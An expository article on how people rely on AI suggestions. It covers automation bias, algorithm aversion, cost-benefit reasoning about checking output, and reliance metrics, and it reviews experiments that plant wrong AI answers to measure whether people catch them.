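# Whether people weigh AI suggestions or accept them unread

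## What it means to engage with a suggestion, and what counts as overreliance

Research on reliance on AI examines whether people read the output of AI systems, whether they check it, and whether they are right to use it. The output may be a few lines of code, a paragraph of a letter, an answer to a question or a proposed diagnosis. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation psychologists, who studied pilots in cockpits where computers did part of the monitoring. Experiments on AI advice multiplied around 2020, mostly with systems that pick one label from a short list. Since then, large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made reliance an issue in almost every kind of desk work.

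Suppose four employees of a charity must each report on the year's evening classes, and an AI assistant offers them all the same paragraph. According to the paragraph, attendance rose by 12 percent because of a new timetable. Ana pastes it into her report without reading it. Ben reads it, confirms the figure in the attendance register and pastes the paragraph in too. Carla rewrites it. David deletes it and writes his own.

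Ana and Ben now have identical paragraphs. A manager or researcher who sees only the finished reports cannot tell which of them checked, and this is the main reason the question is hard to study. The other two reports are also weaker evidence of checking than they seem. Carla may have polished every sentence but left a false figure in place, and David may have deleted the paragraph because he dislikes AI, without reading past the first line.

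Accepting a suggestion, accepting it unread, and being wrong to accept it are therefore different things. Ana accepted the paragraph unread, but her report is no worse for it if attendance did rise by 12 percent. Ben could be wrong even though he checked, because the register itself may contain a mistake.

Critical engagement, which is what Ben did, means reading a suggestion, testing it against something other than itself, and accepting, changing or rejecting it based on the result. The test is the demanding part. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot and inserted plausible errors into its answers. Some participants hesitated over an answer, asked the chatbot follow-up questions, and then adopted the error anyway. They put effort into the suggestion but consulted only the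 chatbot. Liu and colleagues also object to studies that look only at results, because results cannot separate what they call "active rational reliance", as in Ben's case, from "passive blind compliance", as in Ana's.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other information, even correct information that contradicts it. The term dates from the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied it in *Automation Bias* to the errors people make when they use a computer's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", or as a shortcut instead of checking the other instruments. They tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials.

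Overreliance leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a computer has reported a fire that no other instrument shows. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In office work, a lawyer who cites a case that a chatbot invented makes a commission error, and a manager who relies on an AI summary and never learns of the warning it left out makes an omission error.

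In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds with 80 students. Each student flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never would. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

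Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who watched the same instruments without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The aid still improved performance overall. Across all 100 events, the students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67, against 83.68 for the others. They got about eleven more events right when the aid was correct and about six fewer when it was wrong or silent. Automation can thus be beneficial even when it produces automation bias, but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which events people miss. Overlooking an engine warning, which may lead to the loss of the aircraft, is far worse than forgetting a radio call. Skitka's students had nothing so serious at stake, so the experiment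 is stronger evidence that the bias exists than of how often professionals show it.

Complacency, a related idea, is the failure to monitor a system one trusts. A complacent pilot does not check the gauge. Automation bias also includes the pilot who checks it, sees that it contradicts the computer, and sides with the computer. Researchers had usually treated the two separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical work on both, proposed a single model based on attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The two overlap most clearly in omission errors, since someone who has stopped monitoring a system will miss whatever it misses.

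### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Overreliance is the mistake of accepting AI output when it is wrong, or when the person would have done better without it. It is an act, whereas automation bias is a tendency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance similarly, including both accepting incorrect output and handing over a decision that one should have kept. Its example is a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

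That example combines two faults, being mistaken and not checking. A doctor who compared the diagnosis with the symptoms, thought they matched and was misled would also meet the definition. Descriptions of experiments can combine the same two faults. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found 13 that measured overreliance as such. It describes the measure as capturing when users "blindly agree with incorrect advice". The measure counts agreement with incorrect advice, and the review infers that the agreement was blind.

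Researchers also disagree on which cases to count as overreliance. One disputed case is a person who judges wrongly, receives wrong advice, and stays wrong. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts this as overreliance because the final decision matches the wrong advice. The "appropriateness" view, which dates from 2023, gives the case no label because the advice changed nothing. The "dominance" view classifies cases by whether the technology's influence did good or harm, and labels this one "detrimental reliance". Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Two experiments can therefore report different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour.

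When a radiologist and an AI system both detect a fracture, their agreement does not show that the radiologist relied on the system, because the radiologist may have detected it unaided. To get around this problem, 20 of the 22 studies had people commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. This method suits a laboratory better than an office, because few people would write their own paragraph before an assistant offered them one, and Ben did not.

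Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting AI output that is right and would have helped. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". The best-known form of underreliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than a person.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and how each turned out. Others saw results for their own forecasts, for both, or for neither. All of them then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. The model forecast better than people in every study, but people who had seen its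 forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who shrugs off their own bad detour but loses confidence in a satellite navigation system that makes the same mistake. Their participants turned down a whole source of advice in one decision, before seeing any of the forecasts that would count. That is quite different from weighing a particular suggestion and rejecting it. People can reject a suggestion with as little thought as they might accept one, and if David deleted the paragraph unread, he engaged with it no more than Ana did.

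In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat reliance as behaviour and trust as a state of mind, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. The students in Skitka's study thought the monitoring aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who thought the aid was less accurate followed fewer wrong instructions, but a low opinion of a system does not guarantee that a person will check it.

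Appropriate reliance means following AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A high score alone doesn't demonstrate this. Someone who follows every suggestion from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will also be right 95 times in 100, without distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis class this as compliance. A busy person might reasonably settle for it where mistakes do little harm, but it offers no protection in the five cases where the system is wrong.

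### Why adoption is not in itself a fault

Adoption means using AI output in one's own work, whether or not this does harm. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, define it as the extent to which a finished text matches a suggestion in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. They deliberately distinguish it from overreliance. Before their experiment, they checked that the suggestions contained nothing false or misleading, so a participant who borrowed from them was not copying a planted mistake.

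Ben adopted the whole paragraph, which seems reasonable because he knew the figure was right. Rewriting the sentences would have made his report look more like his own work but no more accurate. A measure that treats heavy borrowing as a sign of carelessness would rate Ben the same as Ana and rate Carla above both, even if she had never opened the register.

Adopting AI text can be a mistake even when the text is accurate. Welzel and Vincent consider adoption a concern when the writer does not realise how far the AI has shaped the text, when the borrowing defeats the purpose of the task, or when the result misstates what the writer thinks. A student who hands in a correct AI answer to an exercise in original reasoning has missed the point of the exercise. This is overreliance under the second half of the definition, because the student would have done better without the output.

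### When the AI writes open-ended text

Most of these definitions were developed for output that a person could only accept or reject, such as a gauge that is either in the red zone or not. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures based on such cases don't work for language models, and their reasons affect what overreliance can mean as well as how to measure it.

Some suggestions may have no single right answer. The attendance figure is true or false, but whether the report should open with attendance is a matter of judgement, as is the tone of a condolence letter or advice about changing careers. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by their outcomes, so overreliance would mean relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. This gives researchers something to measure when there is no answer key, though for some kinds of advice the outcome might take weeks to establish.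 Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so the definition could count someone who followed sensible advice as overreliant and miss someone who followed foolish advice. Judging by outcomes moves the measurement further from the moment when the person read the suggestion or didn't.

People can also accept part of a suggestion. Carla might keep the 12 percent figure and drop the claim about the timetable, and she could do this after checking both or neither. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who agrees with a model's argument for one option but chooses the other. Comparing the final decision with the recommendation would show no reliance, even though the user may have been thinking about the argument throughout.

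A suggestion can also influence a writer who doesn't accept it. David's own paragraph may begin with attendance because the deleted one did. Welzel and Vincent raise the possibility that merely seeing a suggestion changes what a writer produces afterward. The sources of an idea are even harder to separate in a long exchange with a chatbot, because an early answer can steer later questions. Liu and colleagues make the related point that an error introduced mid-conversation is often hard to trace from the finished work.

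Open-ended text can still be tested, because it usually contains some statements that are plainly true or false. Liu and colleagues asked participants to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip, tasks with many acceptable answers, and then looked for the planted errors in what people submitted. This method can show that someone let a falsehood through, but it shows less about the framing, emphasis and ideas that the person adopted at the same time.

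### What each kind of evidence can observe

Researchers can observe outcomes, such as the finished work and its errors, and behaviour, such as scrolling, pasting and searching, but they can learn about thinking only from what people report. Ana and Ben differ in behaviour and thinking, but their outcomes match as long as the paragraph is correct. Experimenters can make the outcomes differ with a planted error, a mistake they put into the output on purpose. If the paragraph had claimed 21 percent, Ben would have found the discrepancy in the register, and Ana would have submitted the wrong figure.

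| Kind of evidence | What it can observe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Outcome: whether a known mistake survives into the final work | Whether the person read the mistake and believed it, or never read it |
| Comparison of texts | Outcome: how much of a suggestion remains | Whether the person checked what they kept |
| Interaction logs | Behaviour: pastes, edits, prompts, switches to another window | Attention, and the reasons for each action |
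| Response times | Behaviour: the pause before the next action | What the person did during the pause |
| Eye movements | Behaviour: where a person looked, and for how long | Whether the person understood or doubted the text |
| Think-aloud sessions and replay interviews | Thinking, as people describe it during the work or while watching a recording of it | Whether talking changed the work, or memory the account |
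| Surveys | Thinking and habits, as people recall them | Whether people do what they report |
| Case reports | Outcome: errors that caused trouble in real work | How often people accept output unread and nothing goes wrong |

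## Why people accept suggestions without checking, and when that is reasonable

Ana may have pasted in the attendance paragraph unread because opening the register didn't seem worth the time, or because she meant to check it but was busy with something else. The paragraph may have sounded as if its writer knew the figures, or it may simply have been there when she came to fill the gap. Researchers have developed each of these reasons into a general explanation, namely effort versus benefit, attention, fluency, and defaults. More than one can apply to the same person at once, but they call for different remedies. A reward for accuracy might get Ana to open the register if she had decided it wasn't worth the time, but it would help less if she had meant to check and forgot.

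### Cost and benefit

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable product of how people think. Someone who receives an AI prediction can do the task alone, verify the prediction, or accept it unchecked. Each option takes some effort and brings some benefit, such as pay or professional pride, and people tend to choose the one that seems most worth the effort. This weighing can be subconscious. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss.

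If this is right, people should check more when checking is easier or when they have more to lose from an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues found both effects in experiments with mazes. The theory could also explain why earlier experiments found that showing people an AI's explanation did not reduce overreliance. In many of those experiments, following the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, an explanation of an answer about a long passage saves little effort if the reader must still read the passage to check the explanation.

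This theory can become circular. Effort is subjective, so a researcher can always say afterward that a person who didn't check must have felt that checking took too much effort. The theory is testable only when researchers vary the effort or the stakes themselves, or measure how much people would pay to avoid the effort.

### A worked example

An inequality makes the trade-off easier to see. Let p be the chance that a suggestion contains an error, d the chance that a check catches it, L the cost of an uncaught error, and c the cost of checking. Someone who never checks loses pL on average. Someone who always checks pays c every time and still loses p(1 − d)L to the errors that slip past. Checking is the better policy when

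p × d × L > c

In an invented example, Ana needs 3 minutes to check a paragraph against the register, a check catches 60 percent of errors, and an uncaught error leads to an hour of corrections. Then d × L is 36 minutes, so checking saves time overall only if p is more than 3/36, or about 8 percent. If one paragraph in five is wrong, a check avoids 7.2 minutes of corrections on average. If one in fifty is wrong, it avoids about 43 seconds, which is less than the 3 minutes the check takes.

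The threshold moves a long way when the other figures change:

| Situation | c (minutes) | d | L (minutes) | Checking pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana looks in the register | 3 | 0.6 | 60 | 8.3% |
| The paragraph links to the right page of the register | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.4% |
| Ana only rereads the paragraph | 1 | 0.1 | 60 | 17% |
| An error would take 100 hours to put right | 3 | 0.6 | 6,000 | 0.08% |

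Rereading a suggestion is quicker than checking it against the register, but harder to justify because it catches so few mistakes. A person who lacks the knowledge or sources to spot a mistake may be right not to try. But when an error would have serious consequences, checking is worthwhile even with an excellent model.

When a model's error rate is near the threshold, improving the model can let more errors reach the reader. Suppose a model gets 9 percent of 1,000 paragraphs wrong. A writer who follows the inequality checks them all, catches 54 of the 90 errors and misses 36. An improved version gets 8 percent wrong. Checking would now take more time than it saves, so the writer stops, and all 80 errors go through. Each decision to skip a check is reasonable, because the writer saves 50 hours of checking and spends only 44 more on corrections. But more than twice as many errors now reach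 the reader unnoticed, and the number won't fall below 36 until the model's error rate drops below 3.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the writer bears the loss from mistakes. If a false attendance figure wastes 10 minutes of Ana's time and 50 of a funder's, checking saves Ana time only if more than half the paragraphs are wrong, but it saves the two of them time overall if more than about 8 percent are. Telling Ana how often the assistant errs would not help, because she may know that already. Her incentives change only if she bears some of the funder's loss.

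A writer can also be wrong about p. Someone who thinks 4 percent of paragraphs are wrong, when the true figure is 15 percent, will skip checks that take 3 minutes and save 5.4. This mistake tends to last, since a person who never opens the register does not find out how often the assistant was wrong. Checking also helps the writer estimate p, a benefit the inequality leaves out. Checking one paragraph in twenty would provide an estimate and take two and a half hours per thousand paragraphs.

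*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people depend on feedback to judge an assistant. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Assistants with a record of being right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and assistants with a record of being wrong 21 percent. Among participants without this feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48 percent of the time and the consistently right one 38 percent. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

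Participants were told not to look anything up, so those without feedback had little except their own reasoning to go on. The questions were also hard. Students in a trial run got 47 percent right, about what they would have got by guessing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who could check but don't bother. It does suggest that experience with an assistant doesn't correct a false idea of its accuracy unless people eventually learn the right answers.

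### Attention

The cost-benefit explanation assumes that a person decides, however quickly, not to check. In the attention explanation, the person means to monitor a mostly reliable system but stops noticing what it does. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person is not a dependable solution.

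Checking is difficult partly because rare events are hard to watch for. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites evidence that people cannot sustain efficient attention over hours of monitoring. It adds that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error. An operator who has seen no failure for years may stop checking because their attention has lapsed or because they believe there is nothing to find, and the two causes are easily confused in practice.

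Looking less often counts as complacency only when someone monitors a system less than a "normative rate" and performance suffers as a result, a definition that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as generally agreed. To apply it, researchers must establish how often the person should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automatic, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The best pattern of looking there was the same however reliable the automation was. A participant who looked less as the automation improved would therefore have moved away from the best strategy, even though the same behaviour would have been sensible in the example of Ana's paragraphs.

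Busy people should miss more errors whether their attention lapses or they choose to skip checks that would take time from other things, so workload alone can't show which explanation is right. Raising the stakes is a better test. People who are choosing to skip checks should start checking again once an error would be serious enough. If attention is failing, some errors should still get past people who badly want to catch them, even when a check takes only a glance, and those people should be surprised to learn what they missed.

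Most of the evidence for lapses comes from people, such as pilots, who watch instruments for long periods. It applies only loosely to someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph, because that person is usually looking at the screen when the text arrives. An employee approving the fiftieth AI summary of the day after forty-nine good ones is a closer match.

### Fluency

People often have to judge whether someone knows a subject without being able to test them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, use "mental proof" for an action that certifies something about a person's mind that others can't observe directly. Some mental proofs work because they take effort. A detailed apology takes thought, so it is evidence that the offender cares about the relationship. Others work because only a person with the right knowledge could perform them, as when a job candidate answers an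 obscure technical question. Generative AI weakens both kinds, since anyone can now produce the apology or the answer with a short prompt.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo study how people convince one another. Welzel and Vincent extend the idea to people reading AI output, who may take a consistent tone and orderly structure as signs of understanding and so accept a suggestion with little scrutiny. This habit was reasonable when good prose was hard to produce. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that writing well used to require education and editing, which made polish an imperfect sign of competence. They argue that readers still trust polish now that it takes almost no effort.

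Fluency may mislead people less as they get used to AI. Discussing fake opinions online, Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect that once people generally know a machine can easily imitate a signal, they will discount that signal even when it is sincere.

The evidence is still inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people without expert knowledge of the topics to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some were true and others were polished but invented, such as a history of silk featuring a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". When the summaries had no label, participants gave the invented ones an average of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant reported judging accuracy by how the text "was worded and flowed".

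These readers could not tell true from false, but the experiment doesn't show that polished writing was the cause. Every summary was well written, so there was no clumsy version to compare. The unlabelled true summary was about quantum computing and the unlabelled invented ones were about silk and matcha, so any difference in their ratings could come from the topic rather than the truth. The readers also weren't told that AI might have written the unlabelled texts, so their ratings are weak evidence of how people judge text they know came from a chatbot.

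*Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer to varying the style itself. It passed scientific texts repeatedly from one AI to another and compared readers' reactions to the first and last versions. Readers found the last versions more credible, whether the original had been cautious or assertive. However, the rewriting had made hedged language more assertive, so readers were responding to a change in what the text claimed as well as to its smoother style. Their intentions to act on the information did not rise correspondingly.

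Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured overconfidence more directly. About 300 people saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated it. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models had low confidence in. The two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, got only about half right, and a participant with no warning might reasonably have expected better.

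The choice of questions does not explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants scored about 59 or 60 percent, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored about 75 percent. The models' output therefore contained less warning of error than those probabilities could have provided. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, as one would expect if readers treat length as a sign of knowledge.

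All three studies measured what people believed, not whether they checked. A decisive test of the fluency explanation would hold accuracy, stakes and the effort of checking constant, vary only the polish, and count how many readers opened a source. Under the cost-benefit explanation, polish can reduce checking only by lowering the reader's estimate of the error rate, p. Readers who know the true error rate should then check rough and polished text equally often, but if they respond to fluency itself, they should still check polished text less.

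### Defaults and anchoring

A suggestion can also gain an advantage by coming first. In older research on advice between people, people usually form an opinion and then move only part of the way toward the adviser's. One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from some value and adjust too little. With an AI assistant, the order can be reversed. If its paragraph is on the page before the writer has thought about the matter, the writer starts from that paragraph and adjusts it toward their own views. The paragraph is also a default, which stays unless someone makes the effort to remove it, and some writers describe treating suggestions this way.

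If this explanation is right, we would expect people to keep more of a suggested paragraph when it is already in their document than when the same paragraph appears in a side panel, and less of it when they have drafted their own version first. We would also expect them to keep clumsy suggestions, which the fluency explanation does not predict.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) compared how academic authors edited abstracts written by AI and by people. They made substantially fewer edits to the AI ones. Participants started from a draft in both cases, so a general tendency to keep existing text cannot explain the difference. It came mainly from the text itself, including its readability, rather than from participants' earlier opinions of AI. This seems to support fluency as the explanation, but a better draft also needs less editing, and an author can leave a sentence alone after verifying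 every word. Separating these possibilities would require a record of what participants looked up.

### Is it a bias to defer to a better judge?

A patient who takes a pharmacist's word about a dose is not showing a bias. If an AI system judges better than its user, following it may be the best the user can do. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that where AI outperforms people, those who follow it blindly are likely to score about as well as those who use its explanations carefully, and that removing the person might produce the highest score.

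Results from Steyvers and colleagues support the objection. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, whereas the model was right on 39 percent of those same questions. Their doubts had some basis, since the models were more accurate overall than on the questions where participants disagreed. But participants would have scored slightly higher by accepting the model's answer every time.

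To answer this objection, researchers need to show not only that people agreed with wrong advice, but also that they had a better option that took reasonable effort. One way is to establish that the person's own answer was right before the advice arrived. Another is to put a reliable source within reach, as Skitka did with the gauges in her flight simulator. Her students already doubted the monitoring aid, so by their own estimate a glance at the gauges seems worthwhile, though even that is debatable because mistakes had so little consequence for them.

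Whether it is reasonable to accept suggestions without checking also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. An experimenter who plants mistakes in half of a chatbot's answers has raised the error rate without telling anyone. Participants whose usual assistant is nearly always right may be following a habit that is sensible outside the experiment. A fair test would either announce the error rate or give people a chance to discover it. When Jones and colleagues gave participants that chance, the participants became much less willing to follow the assistant that had been wrong, as they should if their deference is reasonable.

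Finally, researchers have to count what people gain by following good advice as well as what they lose by following bad advice. Welzel and Vincent cite a framework by Guo and colleagues that uses statistical decision theory to measure reliance. They report that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, and attribute this to people following recommendations when their own judgment would have served them better. That cannot be the whole reason, because anyone who followed every recommendation would match the AI exactly. A team does worse than the AI only when its human member overrides good advice. To show that deference is harmful, researchers must compare people's results with what they could have achieved by combining the AI's advice with their own knowledge. In Tri-System Theory, "cognitive surrender" means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, but a lack of scrutiny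 does not show that the person could have used the advice better.

There are also reasons besides accuracy for involving a person. Suppose the charity asks Ana to approve every AI paragraph before it goes to funders, and she approves them all because the assistant is usually right. She will be right as often as the assistant is, and each approval may have been sensible. But the funders believe somebody has compared the figures with the register, and they may have skipped their own checks as a result.

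## Experiments that plant wrong answers

In everyday work, it is often hard to tell which suggestions were wrong, and harder still to know what a person would have done without them. Experimenters can find out both. In a typical design, some participants work alone while others have an assistant that gives right answers to some questions and planted wrong answers to the rest. The experimenters choose at random which questions get wrong answers, so those questions are no harder on average, and any consistent difference in how people respond comes from the advice. Researchers have used this design with doctors and, in a creative task, with suggestions that nobody could carry out. The experiments below use short questions with known answers.

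Suppose Ana receives 20 paragraphs, ten of which contain a false attendance figure. She accepts nine of the ten correct paragraphs and nine of the ten false ones. Her discrimination is the rate at which she follows right advice minus the rate at which she follows wrong advice, which here is 90% minus 90%, or zero.

### Measures of reliance

Suppose Carla answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI system's answer to each, and then answers again. She gets 60 right on her own, and the AI gets 70 right.

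| Carla's first answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answer matches the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 |

Carla ends up agreeing with 60 of the AI's 70 right answers (86 percent) and 24 of its 30 wrong ones (80 percent), so her discrimination is 6 percentage points. The AI contradicted her first answer on 40 questions, and she switched 60 percent of the time whether it was right (15 of 25 cases) or wrong (9 of 15). The 6 points therefore don't show that she could spot the AI's mistakes. They come entirely from her first answers, which matched right advice more often than wrong advice.

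Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that leave out cases where the AI merely confirms a person's first answer:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Carla scores 15 ÷ 25, or 60 percent, on the first and 6 ÷ 15, or 40 percent, on the second. Someone who can't tell whether the AI is right when it contradicts them will switch equally often in both situations, so their two scores will add up to about 100 percent, as Carla's do. Perfect judgement would give 200 percent. Carla's final score still rose from 60 to 66, because the AI was better at the task than she was. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often conflate how people rely on AI with the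 quality of their decisions.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong on half the reviews. Among those who saw the advice without an explanation, participants switched to the AI's answer about 30 percent of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer about 72 percent of the time when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched almost as often for wrong advice as for right advice, and seem to have been reluctant to change their minds at all. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72 percent as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

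For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If Ben guesses that 200 people attended, the AI's estimate is 300, and he settles on 260, he has moved 60 of the 100 toward the AI's estimate, so the weight he gave its advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means that he ignored the advice, and 1 means that he adopted it. The weight is the same whether the true figure was 200 or 300, so it doesn't measure whether he was right to rely on the AI.

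None of these measures sets a standard for how much Carla should rely on the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide one by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. Their baseline is the score from always trusting the better of the two, which here means following the AI every time and getting 70. Their benchmark is the best expected score for someone who makes full use of the information in each case. They also calculate a "mis-reliant" benchmark, the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did but chooses the cases better. A person's shortfall then has two parts:

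reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Only disagreements count toward the rate at which a person follows the AI, so Carla's rate is 24 out of 40, or 60 percent.

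If the questions contain enough information to show who is right, an ideal decision-maker would get 85 of them right, and could still get 84 while following the AI only as often as Carla did. Carla got 66. Of the 19 questions she lost, 1 is due to how often she followed the AI and 18 are due to which questions she followed it on.

Suppose instead that the AI's mistakes look no different from its right answers. The ideal decision-maker would follow it every time and get 70 questions right. Anyone who followed it in 60 percent of disagreements, with no way to choose among them, would average 66, which is what Carla got. In this case, she fell 4 questions short only because she followed the AI too rarely. The same 100 answers could be a reason for her to scrutinize the AI more closely or to defer to it more, depending on whether she could have detected its mistakes.

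Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. Telling such people to trust AI less would not help much, because they need a way to recognise the questions it gets wrong. The main analysis assumes that every question was decidable, as in Carla's first case, and so gives the highest estimate of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

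### Shaw and Nave on cognitive surrender

Calculating the relative reliance scores and Guo's losses requires each person's answer from before they saw the AI's suggestion. Two large chatbot studies from 2026 did not collect these first answers, so they compare people who had an AI with people who did not.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, start from psychology's common distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Their Tri-System Theory adds System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. The theory distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which people use System 3 to support their own deliberation, from cognitive surrender, in which they adopt its answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender may be the best policy when the AI is statistically superior.

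In three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials of one question each. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

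In Study 1, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had access to one. Those without it answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0 percent correctly when its advice was right and 31.5 percent when its advice was wrong. These averages include questions on which participants never opened the chat. They opened it for 54 percent of the questions with right advice and 53 percent of those with wrong advice.

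Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Study 3 paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether they had been right. The table shows what people did when they opened the chat.

| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
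| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Participants under time pressure followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, but the change in their ability to tell the two apart could be due to chance. The effect on accuracy is clearer. On a question with no chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice still got 71.3 percent right when its advice was right, but only 12.1 percent when its advice was wrong.

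Incentives and feedback made people more than twice as likely to override wrong advice, and Shaw and Nave conclude that motivated people start deliberating again. But without AI, these participants also got more answers right than people who received neither, 64.2 percent compared with 42.4 percent. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, to 45.5 percent, and the other group's by about 12 points. In both groups, it eliminated a little under 30 percent of the right answers people would otherwise have given. Incentives and feedback may therefore have helped mainly by getting people to solve more of the problems themselves. This comparison is rough, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effects of money and feedback, since participants got both or neither.

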